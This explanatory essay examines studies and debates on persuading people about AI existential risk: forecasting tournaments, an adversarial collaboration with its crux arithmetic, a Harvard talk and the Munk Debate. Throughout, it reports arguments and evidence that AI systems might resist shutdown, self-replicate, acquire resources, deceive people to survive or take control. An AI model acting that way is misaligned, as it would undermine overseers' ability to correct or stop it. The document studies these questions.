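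Gates's interviews provide a better test, because Gates explained the arguments to everyone. If ignorance were the main obstacle, most newcomers should have been persuaded once they heard the arguments. Roughly 53% of those who had never heard of AI alignment accepted the misalignment argument, compared with about 64% of those who had, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This partly supports Field, since about half of the newcomers called the argument valid after only a few minutes of explanation. But the other half never did, even after hearing replies to their objections. Slightly more than a third of the people who already knew of AI alignment weren't convinced by its central argument either.

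Some of the best-informed researchers are firmly sceptical of instrumental convergence. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, an exchange from 2019, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun answered the charge that he had failed to grasp the idea by writing, "It's not that I don't understand it". He thought it would matter only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines but stupid enough to leave out the safeguards. He added that a second machine, built solely to stop a dangerous one, would win every time if the two had similar computing power. Some philosophers who have studied the idea closely also doubt it, because a system can have some reason to stay on without having a reason to seize control from humanity. More reading about the concept would be unlikely to change these people's minds, because they want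 evidence that machines would try to seize control and that safeguards would fail.

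## Eight weeks of debate between worried experts and sceptical forecasters

Gates talked to each researcher for about an hour, and Field's participants read a single text. More time might have changed more minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, gave its participants months.

### The persuasion tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded them for accurate predictions and for explanations that made other people's predictions more accurate. This is a better incentive than a prize for changing the most minds, because nobody gains by talking others into a mistake.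 But it works only for questions that will be answered soon, which excludes forecasts about 2100.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the median forecasts on AI:

| By 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe (the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years) | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

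The experts thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion.

Some readers blamed the format. Scott Alexander, the blogger who had tested essays on his own readers, suspected that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about extinction from AI. He thought they might not have been able to absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions.

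### How the forecasts on AI turned out

Of the tournament's 172 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that later happened, and the experts had given 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site that summarises the institute's results. The superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

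The comparison of averages may make the experts look more accurate than they were, because it leaves out advances that didn't happen. If we count only events that occurred, someone who gives every event a 25% chance will always look better than someone who gives every event 10%. A fair score has to include forecasts of events that didn't occur.

It's also unclear what this record implies about extinction. Many of the superforecasters' reasons for optimism depended on slow progress, so faster progress should weaken those reasons. But to expect extinction, a person must also believe that AI systems will have dangerous goals and that people will fail to stop them, and none of the 38 questions could settle either point.

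### Twenty-two people who disagreed

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran a smaller and more intensive debate, which they later described in a peer-reviewed paper, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025). The debate was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the organisers expected to put it above 10%. Open Philanthropy, which has long funded work on AI risk, paid for the project, and its staff recommended many of the concerned participants and much of the reading.

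Choosing participants this way made agreement less likely. The sceptics' estimates were still below 1% after four months of earlier debate, so the organisers had in effect left out the forecasters who were easiest to persuade.

Over eight weeks, the participants did the following:

- The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, then of Open Philanthropy, on why this century may be the most important in history. They could also question AI risk experts in three one-hour sessions.
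- Everyone debated on a private online forum, where moderators stepped in if an exchange became combative.
- Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. Each summarised the other's view, and they then looked for evidence that would change their minds.
- Everyone forecast how likely that evidence was to appear by 2030 and how it would affect their p(doom).

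The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The organisers paid them by the hour, for up to ten hours a week.

In this debate, p(doom) meant the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe was either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year. A permanent loss of control that left most people alive did not count. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought the focus on extinction might be misleading, because they considered extremely bad outcomes in general about five times as likely as extinction.

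### Small changes, mostly for other reasons

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. But the concerned group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so it's unclear whether they became more worried.

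Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six attributed the change to the attention policymakers and the public were paying to AI after the release of GPT-4, or to the regulation they now expected. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, citing a public statement by leading figures in the field, apparently the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning about extinction. The statement reassured this expert because it made a serious response more likely. The six reductions total 55 percentage points, 38 of them from these three people.

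Another participant went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but some humans survive. That change had more to do with how catastrophe was defined than with any reassurance about AI. A fifth participant went from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that *Homo sapiens* had been less deadly to other human species than the participant had assumed, and the sixth gave no reason.

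Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one made no change. Arguments about machine goals moved a few of them. One went from 0.4% to 1.1%, partly after accepting that an AI might have no connection with humans, or might pick up and magnify human aggression. Another became more worried after a discussion of instrumental convergence, but later finished with a lower forecast than they started with because they expected regulation to slow AI down.

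The study had no comparison group of sceptics and worried experts who spent the two months without debating each other, so the only evidence of what caused the changes is the reasons people gave. With 11 people in each group, a single person can also move the median.

### The arithmetic of a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger dispute. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted cruxes that would be answered by 2030, so that people wouldn't have to wait until 2100 to learn something. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas. Participants spent ten minutes each on the 33 most promising, and about an hour each on four questions that the team had developed in more detail.

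For each crux, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be "yes" and what their p(doom) would be if it were. Their p(doom) after a "no" can be calculated from those two figures and their current p(doom), because the current value must equal the average of the "yes" and "no" values, weighted by the chance of each answer.

In the report's example, a concerned participant has a p(doom) of 25% and sees a 20% chance that some reassuring event will happen by 2030. If it does, their p(doom) will be 6.2%. If it doesn't, it will be 29.7%:

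0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%

The good news would lower the estimate by 18.8 points, and its absence would raise it by 4.7. The fall is four times as large as the rise but a quarter as likely, so they cancel out on average. Someone who expected to become less worried on average should lower their estimate today.

One sceptic discovered this rule during a call. Their p(doom) was one in 100 million, and they thought there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change it, almost certainly upwards. They realised that these beliefs were inconsistent and that the forecast must already be too low, so they raised it tenfold without having learned anything new about AI.

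To measure how useful a crux is, Rosenberg and colleagues calculate how much its answer would be expected to improve the person's forecast on a logarithmic scale. If an answer changes an estimate from p to q, the gain is:

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

In the example, D is 0.123 for the fall to 6.2% and 0.006 for the rise to 29.7%. Weighting these by the chance of each change gives the crux a value of about 0.029. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.562, so the crux is about 5% as informative as certainty. This was typical, as the median concerned participant's best crux was worth 5.3% of the maximum and the median sceptic's was worth 9.5%.

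### Why the best shared crux closes so little of the gap

A shared crux is a question whose answer would bring two people's views closer together, not just matter to one of them. The best one concerned METR (formerly ARC Evals), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The question was whether METR or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off "in the wild". It was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

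Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a pair whose disagreement it would reduce by a typical amount, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| p(doom) now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| p(doom) after "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| p(doom) after "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A "yes" would widen the gap between Yael and Blake, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. Only a "no" would narrow it. If the chance of a "yes" is 22.2%, a compromise between their two forecasts, the expected gap is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. That is one point less than today, a reduction of just under 5%, or 5.35% on the logarithmic measure that the institute prefers.

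Someone who starts with a very low estimate can't expect to move far. If a sceptic at 0.1% believed there was more than a 10% chance of reaching 1%, that possibility alone should already put their estimate above 0.1%. The median sceptic said a "yes" on the METR question would raise their p(doom) from 0.1% to 1%, but gave a "yes" only a 1% chance, so it adds almost nothing to the expected agreement.

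Time is another limit, since less than a tenth of the period between the debate and 2100 will have passed by 2030. Better cruxes may also exist, and several answers together could have more effect than any one alone, but Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask about combinations.

### Did they misunderstand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. One, which critics of the tournament had suspected, was that the groups hadn't understood each other. In a survey at the end, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and their summaries of their opponents' case largely matched what the opponents had written. Both groups knew, for instance, that sceptics thought it very hard to kill every human and that concerned participants thought technical alignment was unsolved.

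This is moderate evidence against misunderstanding. The researchers judged the match themselves, and a person can repeat an argument correctly without seeing why others find it compelling. Some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Still, a sceptic who spent 80 hours on the project can't have missed the basic argument about machine goals.

### Different expectations for the next few years

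The groups also made different predictions about what would happen by 2030, but no single event they considered would have removed much of their disagreement. Many popular topics were nearly irrelevant. The median person in each group would not have changed their p(doom) at all if the US economy grew by 4% a year, or if the government required companies to test AI systems before release.

Another question was whether AI would solve one of several famous open problems in mathematics by 2030. Sceptics gave this a 20% chance, and concerned participants 10%. AI has since solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. The median sceptic had said that such a result would raise their p(doom) only from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant would have become slightly less worried.

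The questions that mattered most to concerned participants were about progress in alignment and war between major powers. Sceptics cared most about weapons that could kill everyone and AI systems that developers had to shut down for seeking power. Research that resolved one group's doubts could therefore fail to change the other group's views.

### Goals, and a horizon of a thousand years

The groups disagreed much more about what would happen after 2030. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen. The sceptics expected robots to lag behind software, some important tasks to still require people, and society to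 hold back some powerful systems.

The two groups also disagreed about what goals an AI would have. Sceptics accepted that it could have dangerous goals but saw no reason to expect those rather than the many harmless ones. Blake compared humanity to cockroaches, which people kill in their kitchens but don't hunt to extinction. Concerned participants replied that an AI might kill people without hating them, either to take the land and energy they use or to keep them from interfering. Sceptics answered that violence and deception have serious downsides, and that an AI trained on human data would probably pick up human values.

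The two groups disagreed much more about misalignment than about misuse. For extinction that people cause on purpose with AI, the median forecasts were 0.5% among concerned participants and 0.03% among sceptics, a ratio of about 18. For extinction that an AI causes intentionally, they were 12% and 0.02%, a ratio of about 800.

The groups' forecasts were surprisingly close over a longer period and a wider range of harms. The table gives the median chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make the typical person's life miserable (below 4 on a ten-point scale).

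| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies that the concerned group saw a 40% chance of such an outcome within a thousand years, and the sceptics 30%. (The other rows don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median.) The main point of 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) is that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe. Many of the sceptics found their own estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

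The two groups agree less than they appear to, though. Of the bad outcomes before 2100, sceptics thought the most likely was misery caused by people misusing AI, for example in a global surveillance state, while the concerned group was thinking mainly of extinction caused by AI itself. Nobody has shown skill at forecasting as far ahead as 3023, so estimates like 30% and 40% may partly reflect a feeling that almost anything could happen in a thousand years.

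### Long chains of reasoning

The remaining explanation is that the groups saw the world differently, well beyond the subject of AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and predictions of doom usually fail. Concerned participants started from the extinctions that followed the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as the loss of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Everyone agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humanity would survive alongside something much cleverer.

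A concerned participant known as Teshi noticed that both groups multiplied probabilities, but for opposite outcomes. Sceptics listed the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out. Five such things, each with a 50% chance, give extinction a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Concerned participants listed the things that must go right for humanity to survive. Five of those, each with an 80% chance, give survival a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%, which leaves 67% for extinction. (The numbers in both examples are invented.) Neither list is obviously right. Both calculations treat the steps as independent, although an AI that has escaped control would make several of the later failures more likely.

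Sceptics were especially wary of theoretical arguments with many steps. One sceptic, known as Gus, called them "thought experiments not evidence". Sceptics said they would become more worried if someone demonstrated dangerous abilities in a real system, and their answers on the METR question confirm this. Many of the machine-learning researchers whom Gates interviewed had also asked for such a demonstration.

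Participants considered whether researchers would publish at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models showing instrumental convergence. The median person in each group gave a "yes" no value as evidence. One concerned participant said such examples were easy to produce, and Gus had already reviewed a paper that claimed to have one. The sceptics apparently wanted evidence that an AI could do serious harm outside the laboratory, not just that it could behave as the theory predicts.

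Each group also trusted its own kind of expert. The most informative question for sceptics was whether superforecasters would become much more worried by 2030. For concerned participants, the most informative question, apart from one about economic growth up to 2070, was whether several well-known alignment researchers would halve their p(doom). The median sceptic would not have changed their forecast at all in response to that. Trusting different experts can be reasonable, because if people whose reasoning you respect change their minds, they have probably seen something that would convince you too. But it suggests that an appeal to expert opinion works only if the audience already trusts those experts.

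### Where the shared crux stands in late 2026

The METR question stays open until the end of 2030. By December 2026, AI systems had shown parts of what it describes, most visibly in the Hugging Face incident. But it resolves "yes" only if an evaluator concludes that models have all three abilities, and no evaluator appears to have done so.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that, on one interpretation of the wording, the third condition, avoiding being switched off, is much harder to meet than the others. The reader's reasons were that a leading model needs specialised hardware and that the task would take a team of human engineers. A sceptic known as James said in advance that a "yes" might not worry him much, since a model could only just meet each condition and the finding would make people strengthen their safeguards. Some concerned participants thought a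 "yes" could be good news, because it would show that evaluators were catching the danger in time.

It isn't known whether the sceptics have become more worried since 2023, because no later forecasts from the 22 participants appear to be public. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel of 339 experts who make forecasts about AI roughly every month, but these are different people.

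We also can't assume that the sceptics would change their minds as they predicted. In quick forecasts, the concerned participants' median estimate was that two escalating disasters caused by AI would raise their p(doom) to 37%. After about an hour's thought, the median was 17%, lower than where they had started. Concerned participants also often said that new policies would hardly affect their forecasts, yet within weeks several had lowered them because of policy.

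### Stubbornness, weak arguments or different starting points

Karger and colleagues suspect that stubbornness played a part in the 2022 tournament. They argue that the lack of movement in forecasts would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially, but less so if they were looking for confirmation of what they already thought. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were. The lack of feedback also protected the sceptics, who could give a forecast of one in a million without fear of being proved wrong.

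However, people who reason well can also fail to agree. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. If rational people start with identical prior beliefs and know each other's current estimates and rationality, their estimates must be the same. The debaters still disagreed, so at least one of these conditions failed. It was probably the first, because people rarely start with identical beliefs.

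When people start far apart, even strong evidence may not bring them together. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried expert puts it at 25%. They then see evidence that both consider ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Both multiply their odds by ten, which takes the sceptic to about 1% and the expert to about 77%. The gap grows from 25 points to 76, although each has responded correctly. To bring the sceptic up to 25%, the evidence would have to be more than 300 times as likely if a catastrophe were coming, and a forum post can hardly provide evidence that strong.

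Some starting points are still better than others. Forecasts of 0.1% and 25% can't both be well calibrated, and a person who assumes that change is slow should become less confident in that assumption after AI repeatedly advances faster than expected. The debate also doesn't show that the case for machine goals is weak. That case failed to persuade the sceptics, but the sceptics' best arguments also failed to persuade the experts, so the outcome is little evidence of which side is right.

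Adversarial collaborations on other subjects also produce few conversions. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. One scholar said of people's minds, "They just open them a little wider." Nobody who had abandoned a collaboration answered, so the real rate of change may be lower. The survey is also not independent of the AI debate, which Tetlock helped run. The scholars had the advantage of being able to design an experiment together and look at the result, while the AI debaters mostly had each other's reasons and had to wait for real-world data.

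The groups seem to have failed to converge mostly because they started from different assumptions, since they understood each other and disagreed about which kinds of evidence to trust. But the participants' conditional forecasts can also be used to test for stubbornness. If METR or a similar group reports all three abilities before 2031, the median sceptic should raise their forecast from 0.1% to about 1%. Saying they would make that change and then finding a reason not to would be much harder to defend than being unmoved by eight weeks of argument.

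## Talks and debates in front of an audience

The participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate argued for eight weeks and hardly changed their views. People at a public lecture or debate about AI hear perhaps an hour of argument, from speakers trying to persuade them. Organisers asked the audience the same question before and after two such events, a book talk at Harvard University in 2026 and a Munk Debate in Toronto in 2023. The Harvard audience became more worried. In Toronto, support for the worried side fell slightly, but the second count went wrong.

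### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin had collected counterarguments from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. One was that large language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI, because they learn from human writing and so may be better at interpreting what people want.

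About 180 people attended. Kestin and Soares received 129 answers before the event and 113 after it, and matched 89 people who had answered both times. After the event, 29 of these 89 chose a higher band for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment than they had before, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

The median answer went from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Kestin and Soares use the middle of each band to describe this as a rise from 50% to 70%, which makes the change sound larger than it was. Because there were only seven bands, the median can jump 20 points when a few people near the middle move up. The mean, calculated from the same midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

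After the event, participants also said how much they had already known about the argument that AI could pose an existential risk.

| Knew beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 (60%) | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 (39%) | 3 (10%) | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 (22%) | 1 (3%) | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 (20%) | −4 |

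One more person had heard nothing at all about it, and moved up.

### Newcomers and experts

People who knew less were more likely to move up. This holds even without the experts, since 60% of those who knew a little moved up, compared with 22% of those who knew a great deal. If the two groups had been equally easy to persuade, a gap that wide would appear only about 2% of the time.

Kestin and Soares found no significant link between familiarity and people's estimates before the event. Afterwards there was one, because the newcomers' estimates had risen above those of people who knew much more. The well-informed people may have moved less because they had taken the argument into account long ago, but then they should have arrived more worried than the newcomers. Perhaps they also knew the objections, or perhaps a talk with this title attracts only those newcomers who are already anxious.

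The pattern could have been exaggerated because Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, when people surprised by the talk might decide they had known just "a little". Asking beforehand would have avoided this.

The evidence from the ten self-described experts is much weaker. Their average fell by 4 points, as it would if two of the ten each dropped one band. If those two had each been equally likely to go up or down, both would have gone down a quarter of the time. The fact that no expert moved up isn't conclusive either, because a group of ten would contain no rises about 8% of the time even if experts moved up as often as people who knew a great deal. Nobody checked their expertise, so "expert level" could describe a researcher or someone who had read several books.

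Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the one about language models. That is possible, but they are explaining only two people's answers.

### What 3,734 to 1 means

The paper's most impressive figure is a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favour of an upward shift. A likelihood ratio compares how well two hypotheses predict the same data. This one uses only the 35 people who changed their answer:

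1. If each person was equally likely to move up or down, the probability of any particular sequence of 35 moves is 0.5³⁵, or about 2.9 × 10⁻¹¹.
2. If each person had a 29/35 chance of moving up, the probability of a particular sequence with 29 rises and 6 falls is (29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶, or about 1.09 × 10⁻⁷.
3. Dividing the larger probability by the smaller gives about 3,734.

When everyone who moves goes the same way, the ratio doubles with each person. It is 2⁹, or 512 to 1, for the nine newcomers who moved up and 2², or 4 to 1, for the two experts who moved down.

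The ratio of 3,734 somewhat overstates the evidence, because Kestin and Soares chose the 29/35 chance after seeing the data, and no other value fits as well. A stricter test treats every possible chance of moving up, from 0% to 100%, as equally plausible in advance. The ratio then falls to about 588 to 1, which is still strong evidence that moves up and down were not equally likely.

The ratio of 29 rises to 6 falls isn't evidence of how many people the event persuaded. It leaves out the 54 who kept their answer, so it would be the same if 29 answers rose and 6 fell in an audience of 10,000. The ratio also doesn't depend on why people moved. A charming speaker with bad arguments could produce it, as could an audience that wanted to be polite.

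### What else could explain the rise

Kestin and Soares had no comparison group and didn't ask the audience again later, so the rise may have come simply from spending an hour thinking about extinction, and it may not have lasted. Both were on stage, and Soares has argued for years that AI is likely to kill everyone.

The attendees had chosen a talk with an alarming title, and their median estimate beforehand was ten times that of the AI researchers in Grace's 2023 survey. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some may have dropped out because the talk did not impress them. If all 40 had kept their original estimate, the share of people who raised their estimate would drop from 33% to 22%.

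Participants had to assume that companies would develop AI "largely unimpeded by external intervention". This probably raised their answers both before and after the talk, which wouldn't by itself create a difference between them. But people may have read the condition differently the second time. For example, a man might skim it before the talk and answer 50% because he expects governments to step in. After hearing what might happen if nobody does, he might take the condition seriously and answer 70%, even though his view of what will actually happen hasn't changed.

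### Confidence and learning

People also became more confident in their estimates, with the average rising from 2.72 to 3.02 on a scale from 1 (pure guess) to 5 (firm, unchangeable view). Those who raised their estimates tended to gain more confidence, and Kestin and Soares take this as evidence that people had really updated their beliefs and gained clarity.

The evidence is thin, because the correlation between the two changes was 0.29, which means one accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the other. Some of that correlation may come from the answer labels. The survey labelled 40–60% "roughly a coin flip" and 60–80% "more likely than not". It would be odd to call an event a coin flip and claim to be very confident about it, so people who moved up a band may have found it more natural to give a higher confidence rating.

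Learning doesn't always make people more confident, either. A newcomer who hears one good argument and one good objection may rightly end up less sure. At Harvard, the people who knew a little gained the most confidence, 0.80 points, after an hour in which one person gave most of the answers. They may have learned a lot, or underestimated how much they still didn't know.

A talk by an equally skilled speaker who thinks the danger is negligible would be a good test. If it made newcomers just as confident in the opposite view, the gain in confidence would not depend on which speaker was right.

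### Four scientists in Toronto

Four scientists debated the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" in Toronto on 22 June 2023, almost seven months after ChatGPT's release. People who rejected the danger were on stage to answer the arguments for it.

Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Max Tegmark of MIT argued for the motion. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued against it. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed all four shortly beforehand for The Hub, a Canadian news site.

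When Griffiths asked why an AI would want to harm anyone, Bengio gave the self-preservation argument. He said an AI that needs to survive may also need to control its surroundings, which could mean deceiving people. He also said it is very hard to make a machine do what its designers intend. Tegmark compared a misaligned AI to people who cut down a rainforest for money and wipe out species as a by-product.

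LeCun replied that people seek to dominate one another because they evolved as a social species with a hierarchy, while orangutans didn't and have no such desire. He added that engineers will build machines to be subservient, and won't build them if they can't make them safe. Bengio's argument doesn't assume that machines want to dominate, so only LeCun's point about engineers could answer it, and only if they know how to build an obedient machine. LeCun told Griffiths that he had a possible solution but that nobody had built it, so nobody knew if it worked.

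Mitchell replied that AI systems are tools that don't want anything. She was talking about the systems of 2023 and declined to predict the distant future. She also argued that a truly intelligent AI would understand what people meant. Byrnes (2023), in *Munk AI debate*, answers that understanding a rule differs from caring about it, since a sociopath may know that murder is wrong. Byrnes sides with Bengio and Tegmark, but a reader of another account of the debate thought Bengio and Tegmark had missed the chance to make this point on stage.

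The two teams also seem to have understood the motion differently. Byrnes compares it to asking whether fire threatens a city. An outsider may say no because the fire brigade stops fires from spreading, while the fire chief says yes for the same reason. LeCun denied the threat because he expected engineers to deal with it, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge it so that it would be dealt with. A voter who thought AI was dangerous but manageable could have chosen either side.

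### A vote by email

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. According to von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), the second vote failed and the organisers asked people to vote by email. One attendee commented under the post that the voting page hadn't loaded. The first result to appear was 61% to 39%, and the final tally was 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a 3-point swing against the motion and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

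Nobody outside the organisation seems to know how many people voted by email. If each poll used a separate random sample of the audience, a fall from 67% to 64% would be statistically significant by the usual standard only with more than 1,900 votes in each poll.

The people who replied may also have differed from those who didn't. If nobody had changed their mind, but 57% of the motion's opponents and only 50% of its supporters had voted by email, the result would still have been 64% to 36%. Comparing the same people's two votes, as at Harvard, would have ruled this out.

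Even if the count was accurate, the votes at the Munk debate show only the net change in opinion. Six days after the debate, Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but the result would be the same if 20% had switched from yes to no and 17% from no to yes. Open to Debate's *Thoughts From The Lectern* describes a debate on another subject in which 8% of the audience switched in each direction, so those switches cancelled out although 16% had changed sides.

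### Winning without a majority

LeCun and Mitchell won, yet nearly two-thirds of the voters still disagreed with them. Many debate series declare the winner to be the side whose support grows the most, since otherwise the side that the audience already favoured would usually win. But this rule favours the less popular side, because there are more people it could convert.

In Toronto, 67% of the audience started on Bengio and Tegmark's side and 33% on the other. Two equally persuasive teams could have produced the reported final split of 64% to 36%. If each team had converted 9% of the people who disagreed with it, Bengio and Tegmark would have lost six supporters and gained three for every 100 people in the audience.

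*Winning a Debate*, an analysis of 88 debates in the Intelligence Squared series, found six in which the official winner had converted a smaller share of both its opponents and the undecided. In a debate about safe spaces, the side in favour of the motion won over 44% of its opponents and lost only 26% of its supporters to them. But it had started with 57% of the audience and its opponents with 25%, so it lost about 15 of every 100 audience members to them and gained only 11 from them. When at least 60% of the audience supported the motion at the start, the side in favour lost six debates out of seven. Sides opposing the motion showed no similar pattern when they began far ahead, so part of this may be luck.

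Gene Epstein, who runs the Soho Forum debates in the United States, counts only people who vote both times. In *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results*, he also warns that people can cheat by voting insincerely the first time, and he treats margins below 5 points as ties. LeCun and Mitchell gained 3 points and their opponents lost 3, a margin of 6, but the email vote was not limited to people who had voted both times.

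### Who had the better arguments

Viewers' opinions of the arguments depended partly on what they already believed. Von Wendt, who admits he is heavily biased towards the motion, thought LeCun and Mitchell's arguments were far weaker than their opponents'. He suggests that they did well because LeCun seemed moderate beside Mitchell, and because everyone has heard that people always fear new technology. His explanation is a guess, because nobody asked the voters for their reasons.

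A reader who doubts that AI will cause doom thought Bengio was the best of the four speakers and Tegmark the weakest. Another reader found LeCun and Mitchell's points the strongest but moved towards Bengio's position, because LeCun and Mitchell had only made points that the reader already knew and accepted. A yes-or-no vote would probably not have recorded this change.

Even careful listeners could misunderstand what they heard. Von Wendt's summary originally gave Bengio's estimate of existential risk as 10% to 50%. Bengio corrected this in a comment, saying that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop.

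### With and without an opponent

At Harvard, the share of people who put the risk at 40% or more rose from 57% to 65%. In Toronto, support for the motion fell by 3 points. Perhaps arguments about machine goals persuade audiences when their advocate has the last word, but not when a respected scientist answers them. The results of AI Impacts' first round, in which written objections accompanied the arguments, also suggest this. But the Harvard and Toronto events also had different speakers, audiences and questions, and took place almost three years apart.

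Recordings of both events exist, so researchers could test this cheaply. They could randomly assign people to watch the whole Munk Debate, only the speeches for the motion, only the speeches against it, or a debate on another subject. Everyone would give a probability beforehand, immediately afterwards and a month later. If each set of speeches changed its viewers' probabilities a lot and the full debate barely changed them, a speaker's success would depend mainly on whether an opponent replied.
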